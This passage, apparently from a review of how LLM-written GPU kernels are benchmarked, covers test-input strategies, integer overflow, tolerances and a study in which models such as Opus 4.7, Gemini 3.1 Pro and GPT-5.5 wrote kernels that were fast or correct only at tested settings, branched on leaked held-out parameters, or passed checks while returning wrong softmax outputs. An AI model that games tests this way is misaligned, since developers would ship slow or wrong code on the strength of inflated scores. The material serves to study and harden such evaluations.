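Sarkar's explanation is that the benchmark's tolerance exceeded the "constant bias" from the bug, but the error grows with the output. The paper doesn't give the tensor size, input values or tolerance used in the nine passing tests, and Sarkar's online demonstration covers only three kinds of bug. The figures from Du and colleagues also count against the claim, because KernelBench's check caught 91% of their arithmetic faults.

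Some of the other bugs could pass for reasons unrelated to awkward sizes. If a test uses inputs between 0 and 1 and tolerances of 0.01, a leaky ReLU with the wrong slope for negative numbers would pass because no input is negative. A kernel that should divide a vector by its length, but omits the square root when computing that length, would pass the same test on vectors of more than about 29,000 numbers because the correct outputs are all tiny. The SiLU and RMSNorm bugs would fail because, like the GELU bug, they distort ordinary outputs.

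Sarkar classifies the matrix-multiplication bug as size-dependent. The kernel overwrites its running total at each block instead of adding to it, so only the last block counts. The result is correct when the whole sum fits in one block but badly wrong on large matrices like KernelBench's. Only the two softmax bugs clearly need an awkward size to appear.

### Seven ways of choosing test inputs

A companion study, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026), compared seven strategies for choosing inputs, running each of the 26 kernels eight times under each strategy. Each strategy therefore had 80 runs on the ten buggy kernels and 128 on the 16 correct ones.

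| Strategy | Row lengths | Values | Buggy runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Mixed | −10 to 10 | 57 (71%) | 0 |
| Boundary | 1, 3, 7 | −10 to 10 | 62 (78%) | 0 |
| Regular | 128, 256, 512 | −10 to 10 | 51 (64%) | 0 |
| fp32 only | Mixed | −10 to 10 | 59 (74%) | 0 |
| fp16 only | Mixed | −10 to 10 | 59 (74%) | 3 (2%) |
| NaN-injected | Mixed | 5% replaced by NaN, infinity or 0 | 75 (94%) | 93 (73%) |
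| Adversarial | Mixed | Zero, tiny, huge, wide-ranging or non-finite | 79 (99%) | 120 (94%) |

Tests at boundary sizes failed to expose the bug in 22% of runs, but the published rates imply that the boundary and default strategies each exposed all ten bugs, every one in at least one of its eight runs. The two strategies differ by five runs out of 80, which could be chance.

Regular sizes exposed neither softmax bug in 16 runs, while boundary sizes exposed one bug in all 8 runs and the other in 5 of 8. The three misses probably occurred because the row either had length 1, which fills a block of length 1 and leaves no padding, or was longer but contained a large positive number that made the padding negligible.

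Tests at small sizes can also miss a bug. Attention compares vectors of length D and divides the scores by √D, and one of the planted bugs omits this division. The omission changes nothing at D = 1, and its effect grows with D. The boundary strategy caught this bug in 2 of 8 runs, compared with 4 of 8 for the default. That difference may be luck with so few runs, but the bug's dependence on D is a reason to mix large and small sizes.

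The 99% rejection rate for adversarial values is weak evidence that they are the most sensitive test. Some of these inputs are infinities or NaN, and a correct kernel that receives NaN usually returns NaN. The test program treated any NaN in the output as a failure, even when the reference returned NaN in the same place. It rejected buggy kernels for the same reason, so the study doesn't show how many of those rejections were related to the bug. Sarkar recommends using boundary sizes for the pass-or-fail decision and adversarial values only for closer inspection until the program accepts NaN where the reference also returns it.

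Very large finite values also cause false alarms. Du and colleagues rebuilt Sarkar's test from the first paper's description, using inputs with magnitudes spanning six powers of ten, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. When inputs are large and have mixed signs, rounding alone can make two correct kernels differ by more than the tolerance. Sarkar's default inputs stay between −10 and 10, so these rejections aren't a fair measure of the original test.

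### What boundary testing costs

A tensor with three columns takes almost no time to process, and Sarkar says that adding boundary sizes "costs nothing". However, the tester must first describe, for each operation, which dimensions can vary and which must match, such as the inner dimensions of two matrices to be multiplied.

A bigger difficulty is deciding which sizes a kernel must support. KernelBench allows kernels that work at only one size, and a boundary test would reject all of them, including those that deliberately branch on the tested size.

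The tester also has to guess the sizes at which a kernel's behavior changes, which depend on its internal design. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 300 bug reports from seven widely used libraries. One FlashAttention kernel crashed when the attention vectors had length 8 or 16 but worked at 32. A masking error appeared only when the two sequences being compared had different lengths. A DeepGEMM matrix kernel ran blocks in pairs, and at a shape with nine blocks, the ninth waited forever for signals from a paired block that had no work. These libraries also choose among several kernels according to the tensor's shape, so a test at length 3 may run different code from a test at length 4096.

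Comparing outputs can fail to reveal a missing mask even at a tensor size that triggers the error. *Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes a kernel in the flash-linear-attention library that computes gradients for squared ReLU in blocks of 4,096. Given a tensor of 64 numbers, it writes 64 correct results and then 4,032 more past the end of the output, overwriting whatever data is stored there. A test that compares only the 64 outputs passes. Vu and Tan found six bugs of this kind in five libraries. Testers can look for such writes with a memory checker, such as NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer.

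### Errors in very large tensors

Tests on small tensors can't reveal errors that occur only in huge ones. Many kernels compute positions in a tensor with signed 32-bit integers, which go up to 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion. A larger position wraps around to a negative number, and the kernel reads or writes the wrong memory.

The GitHub contributor tmct (2026), in *[Ops] Fix int32 overflow in pointer arithmetic across all Triton kernels*, proposed repairs to about 83 files in flash-linear-attention. The example is a batch of 4096 sequences, each with 576 positions, 8 attention heads and 128 numbers per head. One vector in the last sequence starts at position

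18,869,767 × 128 = 2,415,330,176

which a signed 32-bit integer stores as −1,879,637,120. All ten kernel families that tmct tested at this size crashed before the repair and passed after it.

An overflow can also give wrong results without a crash to alert the user. In FlashInfer, a library for running language models, a similar overflow made an attention kernel read the wrong page of memory and return all zeros (Tracin, 2026, *fix(mla): widen page index to int64_t to avoid 32-bit overflow*). Even KernelBench's enlarged tensors don't always reach the limit. The input to its ReLU task has 1,610,612,736 numbers, three quarters of 2³¹.

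Sometimes an error depends on the input values as well as the tensor size. *Fix int32 overflow in CUDA Gather kernel for large tensors* (justinchuby, 2026) fixes an integer overflow in a kernel that looks up rows in a table. In Google's Gemma 4 model, the table has 262,144 rows of 8,960 numbers, and the overflow affects only rows numbered 239,674 and above, the last 9%. A test with a full-sized table would miss the bug if it looked up only earlier rows.

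Some limits are much lower. Gao and colleagues describe an attention kernel in the xFormers library that stored the number of remaining keys in a signed 16-bit integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. The kernel returned NaN on longer inputs, and an image generator that used it could produce black pictures. The developers switched to a wider integer and added oversized inputs to their tests.

Testing past the 32-bit limit takes far more memory. onnxruntime's *Reduce allocation size in test Gather_oveflow_check from 4GiB to >2GiB* shrank the output of one such test to 46,341 by 46,341, just over 2³¹ numbers, but the output still takes about 2 GiB. tmct ran the flash-linear-attention tests on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, but the proposed change includes only a placeholder for an automated test.

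## Code specialized to the tested configuration

Most of the boundary errors above look like accidents. A model can also write a kernel around the tested size on purpose, often for a good reason, since code for a known size can be faster. Here are three such kernels, in outline, for a layer with C channels:

```
// Written for 64 channels only
fast_64(x);

// Correct for any number of channels, but slow unless C is 64
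if (C == 64) fast_64(x); else slow_but_correct(x);

// Wrong unless C is 64
if (C == 64) fast_64(x); else wrong(x);
```

A kernel specialized to 64 channels may have a slow but correct fallback for other sizes, an incorrect fallback, or none. With 64 channels, all three versions give the same output at the same speed, so KernelBench scores them the same. A program that always has 64 channels can use any of them. If the number varies, the slow fallback slows the program down and the incorrect one corrupts its results. The version without a fallback is safe if it stops with an error at other sizes, but if it runs anyway, it can do as much harm as the incorrect fallback.

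### A loop fixed at 64 channels

GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel of this kind for a KernelBench task that ends with LogSumExp, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all channels. The task's network has 64 channels, and the kernel's main loop always stops at 64. Because the limit is fixed, the compiler can *unroll* the loop, replacing it with 64 written-out steps, and keep intermediate values in registers, the GPU's fastest memory. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

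The kernel is still correct with fewer than 64 channels because the loop ends early. If there are more than 64, it ignores the extra channels without warning. With 128 channels of equal value, for example, the result would be too low by ln 2, or about 0.69.

Another GPT-5.5 kernel computes dot products in a vision transformer, a network that represents pieces of an image as vectors. Its loops stop at 128, the vector length in the test, so at the reference's default length of 512 it would add up only the first quarter of the terms in each dot product. Its speedup was 1.7.

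These are the two kernels that both language-model judges flagged and Zhang and colleagues then cleared. The judges had been told to assess whether each kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, not just the tested shapes. The researchers considered this stricter than the benchmark requires and said that a human CUDA engineer would use the same technique. They thought testing other shapes would penalize a legitimate optimization.

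This is a good argument for allowing fixed loops, but not for returning wrong numbers above 64. A check before the launch could raise an error or switch to a general kernel, with almost no overhead. The kernel also gains speed from doing several operations in one pass, and the paper reports no timing for a version with a variable limit, so it's unclear how much of the 2.2-fold speedup comes from the fixed limit.

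*Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) compared fixed and variable sizes for a chain of elementwise operations. The version that accepted any size ran 3.2–10.8% slower than versions compiled for each size, but it took about 0.8 seconds to compile, while compiling separately for four new sizes took 2.5 seconds in total. The slowdown could be larger for kernels like GPT-5.5's, which keep many values in registers.

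*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* takes the opposite view from Zhang and colleagues. It argues that the reference defines what a kernel must do, because developers offer these kernels as drop-in replacements for PyTorch modules, and it proposes that benchmarks require kernels to work at different shapes. In a public collection of kernels that had already passed another system's checks, 420 failed a test at new shapes, or 18.1% of the kernels the test applied to. In Sakana AI's archive, 37 of 213 failed.

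These counts include both kernels that reject a new shape and kernels that return wrong numbers, although an error message is much less dangerous than a wrong result. The shape test also has a weak control. The developers ran seven of their own kernels through the verifier to show that it accepts correct code, but the shape test applied to only one of them.

### What an input contract would settle

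A written contract would settle whether the 64-channel kernel has to support 128 channels, which is the only point in dispute. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a contract that defines the valid inputs, the reference, the library routines a kernel may call and the rules for timing it. If the contract allows only 64 channels, the kernel is correct whatever it returns at 128, but under a contract that allows any number, one wrong result at 128 is enough to reject it. The vision transformer task especially needs a contract, because its test uses one vector length and its reference defaults to another.

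A contract doesn't find the errors, however. Li and colleagues planned 16 tests for each kernel, covering different values, shapes, data types and memory layouts as well as repeated calls. The tests caught 10 of 12 deliberately faulty kernels, and one of the two they missed was specialized to a shape.

A contract that covers only correctness also permits fast paths with slow but correct fallbacks. Libraries can use these to serve many sizes. *CAKE* (2026), a system for developing kernels, first tunes kernels for individual shapes. It then groups the shapes, puts a condition in front of each specialized version, and adds a general fallback. It tests how well the result generalizes by measuring speed on shapes it didn't use for tuning.

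A kernel with a branch for a particular shape can still perform well on shapes outside the test. *ForgeStencil* (2026) generates code for stencils, which update each point of a grid from its neighbors. Its kernels contain many shape-specific branches, but their average speedup was 4.04 on long or thin grids that the tuning hadn't targeted, almost the same as the 4.11 on cubes. Lange and colleagues found that kernels for layer normalization and a small linear network lost speed at new shapes, while kernels for a block of an image classifier kept theirs.

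### Sixteen speedups that didn't carry over

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often an automated search produces kernels that do well only at the tested settings. The 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography, were in Metal, Apple's GPU language. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each started from a simple working kernel and proposed one revision per round, for 10 to 15 rounds.

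A test program ran each revision at several settings, usually three, and reported its correctness and speed to the model. The program kept a revision only if it scored higher than the best kernel so far, and any wrong output meant a score of zero. After the last round, the program ran the winning kernel at a *held-out* setting, with a new size, parameter or data distribution, and did not report these results to the models. The task descriptions required kernels to handle parameters supplied at run time, so a kernel that worked only for the tested values broke the rules.

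Of the 65 completed runs, 53 ended with a kernel at least 5% faster than the original at the tested settings. Sixteen of these 53 kernels (30%) failed to transfer, meaning that at the held-out setting they were less than 5% faster than the original or gave a wrong result. Most of these failures were losses of speed. Ten of the 16 kernels were correct but slower than the original, four were correct and about as fast, and two gave wrong results. Those two are about 4% of the 53 winning kernels, though a single extra setting could easily miss other errors.

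Gallego sorts the kernels into four types. The speedups in this table are relative to the original kernel:

| Type | Failures | Example | Tested settings | Held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast path for the test, slow fallback | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14x | 0.90x |
| B: wrong code on an untested path | 2 | hmc, Opus 4.7 | 10.6x | Wrong output |
| C: branch for a disclosed held-out setting | 0 (4 passed) | Keccak, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4x | 15.7x |
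| D: method suited only to the test data | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87x | 1.02x |

The other two failures were harmless. Memory speed already limited the original kernel at the held-out size, so there was no room for improvement.

**Type A.** Sumcheck is a method for verifying a large sum, and the task multiplies entries from d tables. Every tested setting had d = 2, and Opus wrote a separate path for it:

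```
if (d == 2) { /* three multiplications, no loop */ }
else        { /* general loop */ }
```

The task description prohibited writing parameter values into the code as constants. Opus's kernel complies with this rule by reading d at run time, but then branches on its value. The general loop gives correct results at the held-out value of 3.

The branch may not be the main cause of the slowdown, because the held-out setting also used a different prime for its arithmetic. In a repeat run, Opus wrote no branch for d = 2 but optimized multiplication only for the tested prime. The new kernel slowed down about as much, to 0.89 times the original speed.

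Some type A kernels have no special branch. For a task that multiplies polynomials, Opus rewrote a shared routine to use a small table in each thread. The tested settings use the routine three times per thread. The held-out setting uses it 15 times, which needs more registers than are available and pushes data into slower memory. The kernel ran at 2.1 times the original speed in the tested settings, but at about a third of the original speed in the held-out setting.

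**Type B.** The hmc task draws random samples from a probability distribution in D dimensions. The tests used 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and Opus wrote specialized code for each:

```
if (D == 8)       run_8();
else if (D == 16) run_16();
else              run_32();
```

At the held-out setting of 24 dimensions, the kernel runs the code for 32 and gives a wrong result.

The other wrong kernel, which Gemini wrote for a cryptographic task called logup_gkr, ran 36.5 times as fast as the original in the tests. It contains separate arithmetic for two prime numbers, but the tests used only one of them. For the other prime, p, the kernel computes remainders by multiplying by a precomputed constant instead of dividing by p. The constant should be 2⁶⁴/p rounded down, which is 9,162,596,893, but Gemini's is 5 too large. This error makes some estimated quotients one too high, so the resulting remainders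 are wrong.

A kernel for this task could be fast without this error. GPT-5.5 used the right constant, and its kernel was 46 times as fast as the original in the tests and 27 times as fast at the held-out setting.

**Type C.** Keccak is a family of cryptographic hash functions. The task description revealed that the held-out test would use a variant called SHAKE128, and Gemini wrote a branch that recognizes its parameters:

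```
if (rate_bytes == 168 && out_bytes == 256) { /* fast SHAKE128 code */ }
```

The kernel passed the held-out test, but the result gives no information about its fallback for other parameters. Gallego counts the four kernels of this type as successful transfers, so they do not count toward the 30% failure rate.

**Type D.** One task sorts points into numbered buckets and adds up each bucket. Gemini's kernel gives each bucket to a single thread:

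```
for each point p:
    if (bucket(p) == my_bucket) total = total + p;
```

This is efficient when the points are spread evenly across buckets, as they were in the tests. In the held-out data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, so one thread did much of the work while others waited. The output was still correct. Opus used a different method on this task, but its speedup also fell, from 8.36 to 1.18. Gallego counts that result as a success.

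The language model Claude Fable 5 assigned the types, citing specific code or measurements for each, and Gallego reviewed them. A second model that hadn't seen these labels agreed on 15 of 21 kernels, so the exact split is uncertain. The count of two wrong results doesn't depend on the labels. All the runs used one kind of Apple chip, with one run per combination of model and task, so the rates could change considerably in a larger study.

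### When the task description names the held-out setting

The type C kernels exist because three of the 12 cryptography task descriptions mistakenly revealed the held-out setting. Gallego reran these three tasks with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once with the held-out setting removed. Given the original descriptions, the models wrote a branch for the held-out setting in four of nine winning kernels. All four branches disappeared when the descriptions were redacted.

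In a task that computes chains of hashes, GPT-5.5 added one new branch with special code for 32-byte hashes, the held-out width. The model could guess this width because it is part of a public standard. It also optimized the other widths, and the kernel ran about 21 times as fast as the original at the held-out setting.

Seven of nine kernels passed before redaction and eight of nine passed after. Gallego argues that the disclosure had hidden a weakness in one case. GPT-5.5's kernel for Kyber, an encryption standard, had a held-out speedup of 2.31 with the original description but only 0.68 with the redacted one. But on the same task, Opus went from a wrong result to a speedup of 2.29, and Gemini went from 0.54 to 2.17. Each condition was run only once, so these changes could be chance. The branches are stronger evidence, because they checked for the specific values that the descriptions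 revealed.

Hiding the test settings can also hinder legitimate specialization. To prevent exploits, Zhang and colleagues removed test details from their prompts, including the exact dimensions, even though they argue elsewhere in the paper that fast kernels depend on knowing them.

### How much feedback can inflate a score

The more feedback a search gets from its tests, the more it can raise a kernel's test score without improving the kernel elsewhere. Gallego derives a limit on this inflation for a search that receives k bits of feedback in total and scores each kernel by its average over N randomly drawn test settings. A yes-or-no answer, such as whether the new kernel beat the old one, is one bit.

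With k bits of feedback, there are at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ kernels that the search could ever propose, counting the original. For any one of them, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its average on the N test settings exceeds its true average by more than r. That probability is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²), where B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. Multiplying by the number of kernels gives a limit on the probability that the search finds any kernel with a score inflated by more than r. If we call this limit β and solve for r, we get

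r = B · √(((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N)

For a fixed β, the limit on inflation is therefore of order √(k/N). With ten rounds of yes-or-no feedback, three test settings and β = 5%, r is 1.33B, which is more than the whole range of scores, so the formula provides no guarantee. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings. Gallego's program reported detailed speeds instead of yes-or-no answers, and with that much feedback, reducing r to the same level would take about 67,000 settings.

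A second theorem shows that the limit can't be improved by more than a constant factor. If kernels can recognize their test settings and behave differently at each, a search can use yes-or-no comparisons to inflate a score by order √(k/N) without changing the kernel's true average. Gallego checked both proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking two standard inequalities as given.

The theorem only shows that some search can achieve such inflation, though the paper calls it inevitable. The formula also assumes randomly drawn settings, while the experiment used a few fixed ones. Because the formula concerns average scores, it doesn't rule out a kernel that does well on average but gives wrong results at a rare setting.

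### Varying sizes and values together

A test that changes only the size misses the ReLU shortcut, which runs only at the tested size. The 64-channel kernel has the opposite problem, since it is correct at the tested size and fails only with more channels:

| Kernel | New values at the tested size | Usual values at a new size |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a shortcut at the tested size | Fails on negative numbers | Passes |
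| Loop fixed at 64 channels | Passes | Fails above 64 channels |
| hmc code for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions | Passes | Fails at 24 dimensions |

Testing unusual values and new sizes separately can still miss errors. For example, a ReLU kernel could be correct at the tested size but return its input unchanged at every other size. It would fail only on negative numbers at a new size, so testers should try unusual values at both the original size and new ones.

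The new sizes also have to trigger the fault. The 64-channel kernel, for example, would pass a test with 32 channels. The number of channels is a setting of the network, so the tester has to build a new network to change it, not just supply a different input.

### Choosing settings that a model can't list

A secret held-out setting is of little use if it has only a few plausible values. Cryptographic standards like Kyber use a handful of well-known moduli, such as 3,329, 12,289 and 8,380,417, and a model can write a branch for each. Gallego recommends drawing the setting from a range too large to list, such as 100,000 sizes that aren't limited to powers of two.

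The benefit can be calculated. Suppose a kernel has special branches for L exact values, each of which can raise or lower its score by up to σ, and no value has a probability above μ. On average, these branches can inflate the score by at most

2σL · √(μ/N)

With 128 branches, 2048 test settings and 100,000 equally likely sizes, the score inflation is about 0.018σ. In a simulation with a short list of possible values, a search of the same length inflated the score by about 0.14σ, nearly eight times as much.

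In two of the scientific tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote fast paths for the power-of-two grid sizes used in the tests, but the speedups didn't extend to the held-out sizes of 192 and 1536.

Unpredictable sizes only protect against branches that check for exact values. A kernel can also branch on a range, such as all sizes above 1000, or rely on evenly spread data, as Gemini's bucket kernel did. Gallego therefore also recommends changing the data distribution and measuring speed as well as correctness at the held-out setting. Searching the code for conditions on parameter values is an easy first step, but it wouldn't have found Gemini's wrong constant. Random sizes can also miss errors that occur only at a few lengths, so testers need to include boundary sizes deliberately.

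## Tolerances wide enough to accept wrong answers

Even well-chosen test values and sizes won't catch a wrong answer if the tolerance is wide enough to accept it. A tolerance of zero would reject correct kernels that add numbers in a different order from the reference, so a tester has to allow some error. The right amount depends on how many numbers the kernel adds and on their order and signs.

### How rounding error grows in a sum

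Suppose a kernel adds N numbers one at a time. The hardware rounds the running total after each addition, which changes it by a relative error of at most u, the unit roundoff. As *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) sets out, the computed total after k numbers is

ŝₖ = (ŝₖ₋₁ + aₖ)(1 + δₖ), with |δₖ| ≤ u

Each rounding affects everything added so far, so the first number goes through N − 1 roundings and the last through only one. If every rounding had the largest possible error in the same direction, the first number would be multiplied by (1 + u)ᴺ⁻¹, or about 1 + Nu when Nu is small. The error in the total is therefore at most about

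N · u · (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_N|)

Roundings usually go up about as often as down, so most of the error cancels. A random walk of N steps typically ends about √N steps from its start, and the typical error after N roundings is likewise proportional to √N instead of N.

In fp32, the unit roundoff u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The worst-case relative error from summing a million positive numbers is therefore 10⁶ × 6 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.06, which is six times KernelBench's original relative tolerance of 10⁻². The typical error is about 10³ × 6 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.00006, a little below the current tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

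A GPU kernel would rarely add a million numbers in one chain. It might give each of 1,024 threads about 977 numbers and then add the subtotals in pairs, so no number goes through more than about 990 roundings. If the kernel adds in pairs from the start, each number goes through only 20 roundings, because 2²⁰ is about a million. *Probabilistic Error Analysis of Limited-Precision Stochastic Rounding* (2026) gives the general rule that the worst-case error of a pairwise sum of N numbers grows with log₂ N.

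| Method for adding 10⁶ numbers | Roundings per number, at most | Worst case | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running total | 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.00006 |
| 1,024 threads, then pairs | 990 | 0.00006 | 0.000002 |
| Pairs throughout | 20 | 0.000001 | 0.0000003 |

The √N estimate assumes that rounding errors are random and average zero. Ordinary rounding is deterministic, so *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) calls the estimate only a rule of thumb for it. The estimate fails when the same error repeats. In an example from *Beyond atol and rtol*, a program adds 4,096 products, each of them one times a number that bf16 has rounded up by 2⁻⁹. The sum is off by exactly 8, while a model with independent errors would allow only 1.42. Tensor Cores can also truncate instead of rounding, so every error moves the result toward zero.

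Cancellation is a bigger problem. The error scales with the sum of the absolute values, which can be far larger than the result. In fp32, a kernel that works from left to right computes 1,000,000 + 0.3 − 1,000,000 as 0.3125, because numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart. A kernel that subtracts the millions first gets 0.3. Both kernels are correct, but their results differ by nearly a hundred times what a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ allows.

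Numerical analysts call the ratio Σ|aᵢ| / |Σaᵢ| the *condition number*. El arar, Filip and colleagues show in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) that the relative error of each output in a network layer is proportional to this ratio, which can vary widely between outputs of the same layer. In a test by Du and colleagues with sums of 4,096 terms, scaling mixed-sign inputs by 300 made a correct kernel fail at a tolerance of 10⁻². Much larger inputs did not make it fail when they all had the same sign.

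### A softmax kernel that can return zeros

KernelBench's softmax task has rows of 393,216 numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of e^x is e − 1, or about 1.72, so the sum that softmax divides by is about 676,000. Every correct output therefore lies between about 1/676,000 and e/676,000, or 0.0000015 and 0.000004.

A kernel that returns only zeros is wrong by at most 4 × 10⁻⁶, so it passes at tolerances of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. It would also pass with PyTorch's strict defaults for fp32, which include an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵.

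In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal looked for this flaw in the first 60 single-operation problems. They found four on which a tensor of zeros passes at the bf16 tolerance, two of which also accept it at the fp32 tolerance:

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros at 10⁻⁴ (fp32) | Zeros at 10⁻² (bf16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.0000040 | Pass | Pass |
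| Divide a tensor by its overall length | 0.000040 | Pass | Pass |
| Minimum along one dimension | 0.0036 | Fail | Pass |
| Divide each row by its length | 0.0068 | Fail | Pass |

Two generated softmax kernels in their bf16 experiments had already passed this way. One applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of to whole rows. Each block summed to 1, so each row of 393,216 numbers, or 384 blocks, summed to 384 instead of 1. The outputs were about 384 times too large but still only about 0.001. The kernel scored a speedup of 1.74, and the researchers considered it their best result for two days. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would have rejected it.

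The other kernel measured a 283× speedup. It wrote only 0.3% of its output, and its rows summed to 0.0026 instead of 1. Since 1,024 entries make up 0.0026 of a row, the kernel probably computed one block of that size per row and skipped the other 383. If the rest of the memory held zeros, it would also pass at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The researchers investigated it only because softmax has to read and write every number, which makes a 283× speedup physically impossible. An automatic cheating detector had missed both kernels because it checks for calls to library routines, and these kernels made none.

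The same tolerance accepts larger relative errors as rows get longer, because softmax outputs shrink in proportion. Du and colleagues calculated that a tolerance of 10⁻² can pass a relative error of up to 39% for rows of 64 numbers and about 250,000% for rows of 393,216. Taking the logarithm of the outputs for the longer rows gives numbers near −13, so a tensor of zeros then fails by a wide margin.

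A benchmark designer can avoid the flaw by choosing data that give larger outputs or by dropping the task. The output-range filter in robust-kbench would drop all four tasks. Agarwal and colleagues nearly repeated the mistake in their own benchmark, where one task's largest output was 0.0125. After they rescaled that task's data, the largest output in every task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

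### What happens when the tolerance is tightened

A stricter tolerance catches more errors. Du and colleagues estimated that lowering it from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ exposed another 4.5% of their planted faults, slightly more than the 4.0% exposed by testing inputs at four scales. But they treated 10⁻² as KernelBench's official tolerance, and its current fp32 tolerance is already 10⁻⁴.

Zhang and colleagues compared 10⁻³ with 10⁻⁴ for seven models. These are the results for single operations, with average speedups over PyTorch for the problems each model solved:

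| Model | Correct at 10⁻³ | Correct at 10⁻⁴ | Speedup at 10⁻³ | Speedup at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 73% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 75% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 80% | 0.58 | 0.70 |

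With the stricter tolerance, GPT-5.5's kernels went from slower than PyTorch on average to faster, though the kernels themselves hadn't changed. The average covers only solved problems, and the 16 that dropped out had slow kernels. If the scores on the other 83 stayed the same, those 16 kernels ran at about a sixth of PyTorch's speed on average.

Zhang and colleagues say that the stricter tolerance rejected correct kernels with long sums, whose rounding error approaches 10⁻⁴. But they give the unit roundoff 2⁻²⁴ as 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, which is actually 2⁻²³, and this doubles their error estimate for a million numbers. They also apply the √N estimate to parallel sums, where each number goes through far fewer roundings. Softmax, one of their three examples, can't have dropped out for this reason, because its outputs are so small that even zeros pass at 10⁻⁴. They don't list the 16 problems that dropped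 out or compare the kernels with a more precise reference, so some of the rejected kernels may have contained real mistakes.

Averaging speedup over only the accepted kernels creates a selection effect. The average can rise because the test rejected slow kernels, so it means little without the share of problems solved.

People who write kernel libraries also have trouble choosing tolerances. *Beyond atol and rtol* examined the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened test tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in Liger-Kernel, a library for training language models, has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. In vLLM, which runs language models, a test missed a kernel that read from the wrong memory position. The test set its absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5 and compared only a small part of the output.

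Developers sometimes loosen a tolerance because the reference is less accurate than the kernel. For one output of a gradient kernel, Liger-Kernel's bf16 result was 0.00146484 and the fp64 result was 0.00146491, but PyTorch's bf16 reference gave 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. A tester who compares the kernel with an fp64 reference doesn't need to allow for that error.

The tolerance that correct kernels need also varies with the inputs. Correct versions of a similar gradient kernel needed a tolerance of 0.00625 against PyTorch's output on normally distributed inputs, but 0.125 on rows of numbers close to zero. Using 0.125 for both would accept errors on the normally distributed inputs up to 20 times larger than the tolerance they need. Comparing against an fp64 reference instead changes which inputs need the widest tolerance, but doesn't remove the problem.

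### Measuring the error relative to the output

The softmax failure comes from comparing tiny outputs with a fixed allowance. Agarwal and colleagues instead scale the error by the size of the output. If y is the reference output and ŷ the candidate's, they require both

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02 and max|ŷ − y| / max|y| < 0.05

Here ‖y‖ is the tensor's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They add two further checks. One compares the share of nonzero outputs with the reference's share, which catches kernels that leave most of their output unwritten. The comparison with the reference is necessary because some outputs should be zero. For example, a correct product of upper-triangular matrices has nonzero values in only about half its entries.

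The other check tests an *invariant*, a property that every correct output has. Softmax rows must sum to 1, and a vector divided by its length must have length 1.

The checks have different blind spots. This table gives calculated results for five wrong kernels on the softmax task, assuming that unwritten entries are zero:

| Wrong softmax kernel | Error relative to norm | Error relative to maximum | Nonzero outputs | Row sum |
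|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns zeros | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Softmax over blocks of 1,024 | 383 | About 400 | 100% | 384 |
| Computes one block per row | 1 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.0026 |
| Returns 1/393,216 everywhere | 0.28 | 0.37 | 100% | 1 |
| Leaves one of the 4,096 rows at zero | 0.016 | 1 | 99.98% | 0 in that row |

The kernel with blocks of 1,024 fills its whole output and passes the check on nonzero outputs, so the researchers are wrong that any one of their checks detects both of the kernels they found. A kernel that ignores its input and returns 1/393,216 everywhere has rows that sum to 1, which contradicts their claim that a kernel can't satisfy an invariant by accident.

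The norm can hide an error confined to a small part of a large tensor, such as the missing row in the table. The maximum catches that row, but it can miss errors in small outputs when outputs differ greatly in size. If the largest output is 100, every output can be off by almost 5 and still pass, including those that should be 1. A tester can reduce this problem by applying the formulas to each row separately.

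Dividing each error by its own reference value is a poor alternative because it makes harmless errors look enormous where the reference is near zero. When Agarwal and colleagues tried this with a minimum divisor of 10⁻¹², three correct convolution kernels appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

### Calculating the allowance from the computation

The thresholds of 0.02 and 0.05 are still hand-picked. A tester can instead calculate how much rounding error to expect. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* uses the √N rule with a safety factor of 4:

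atol ≈ 4 · ε · √N · scale

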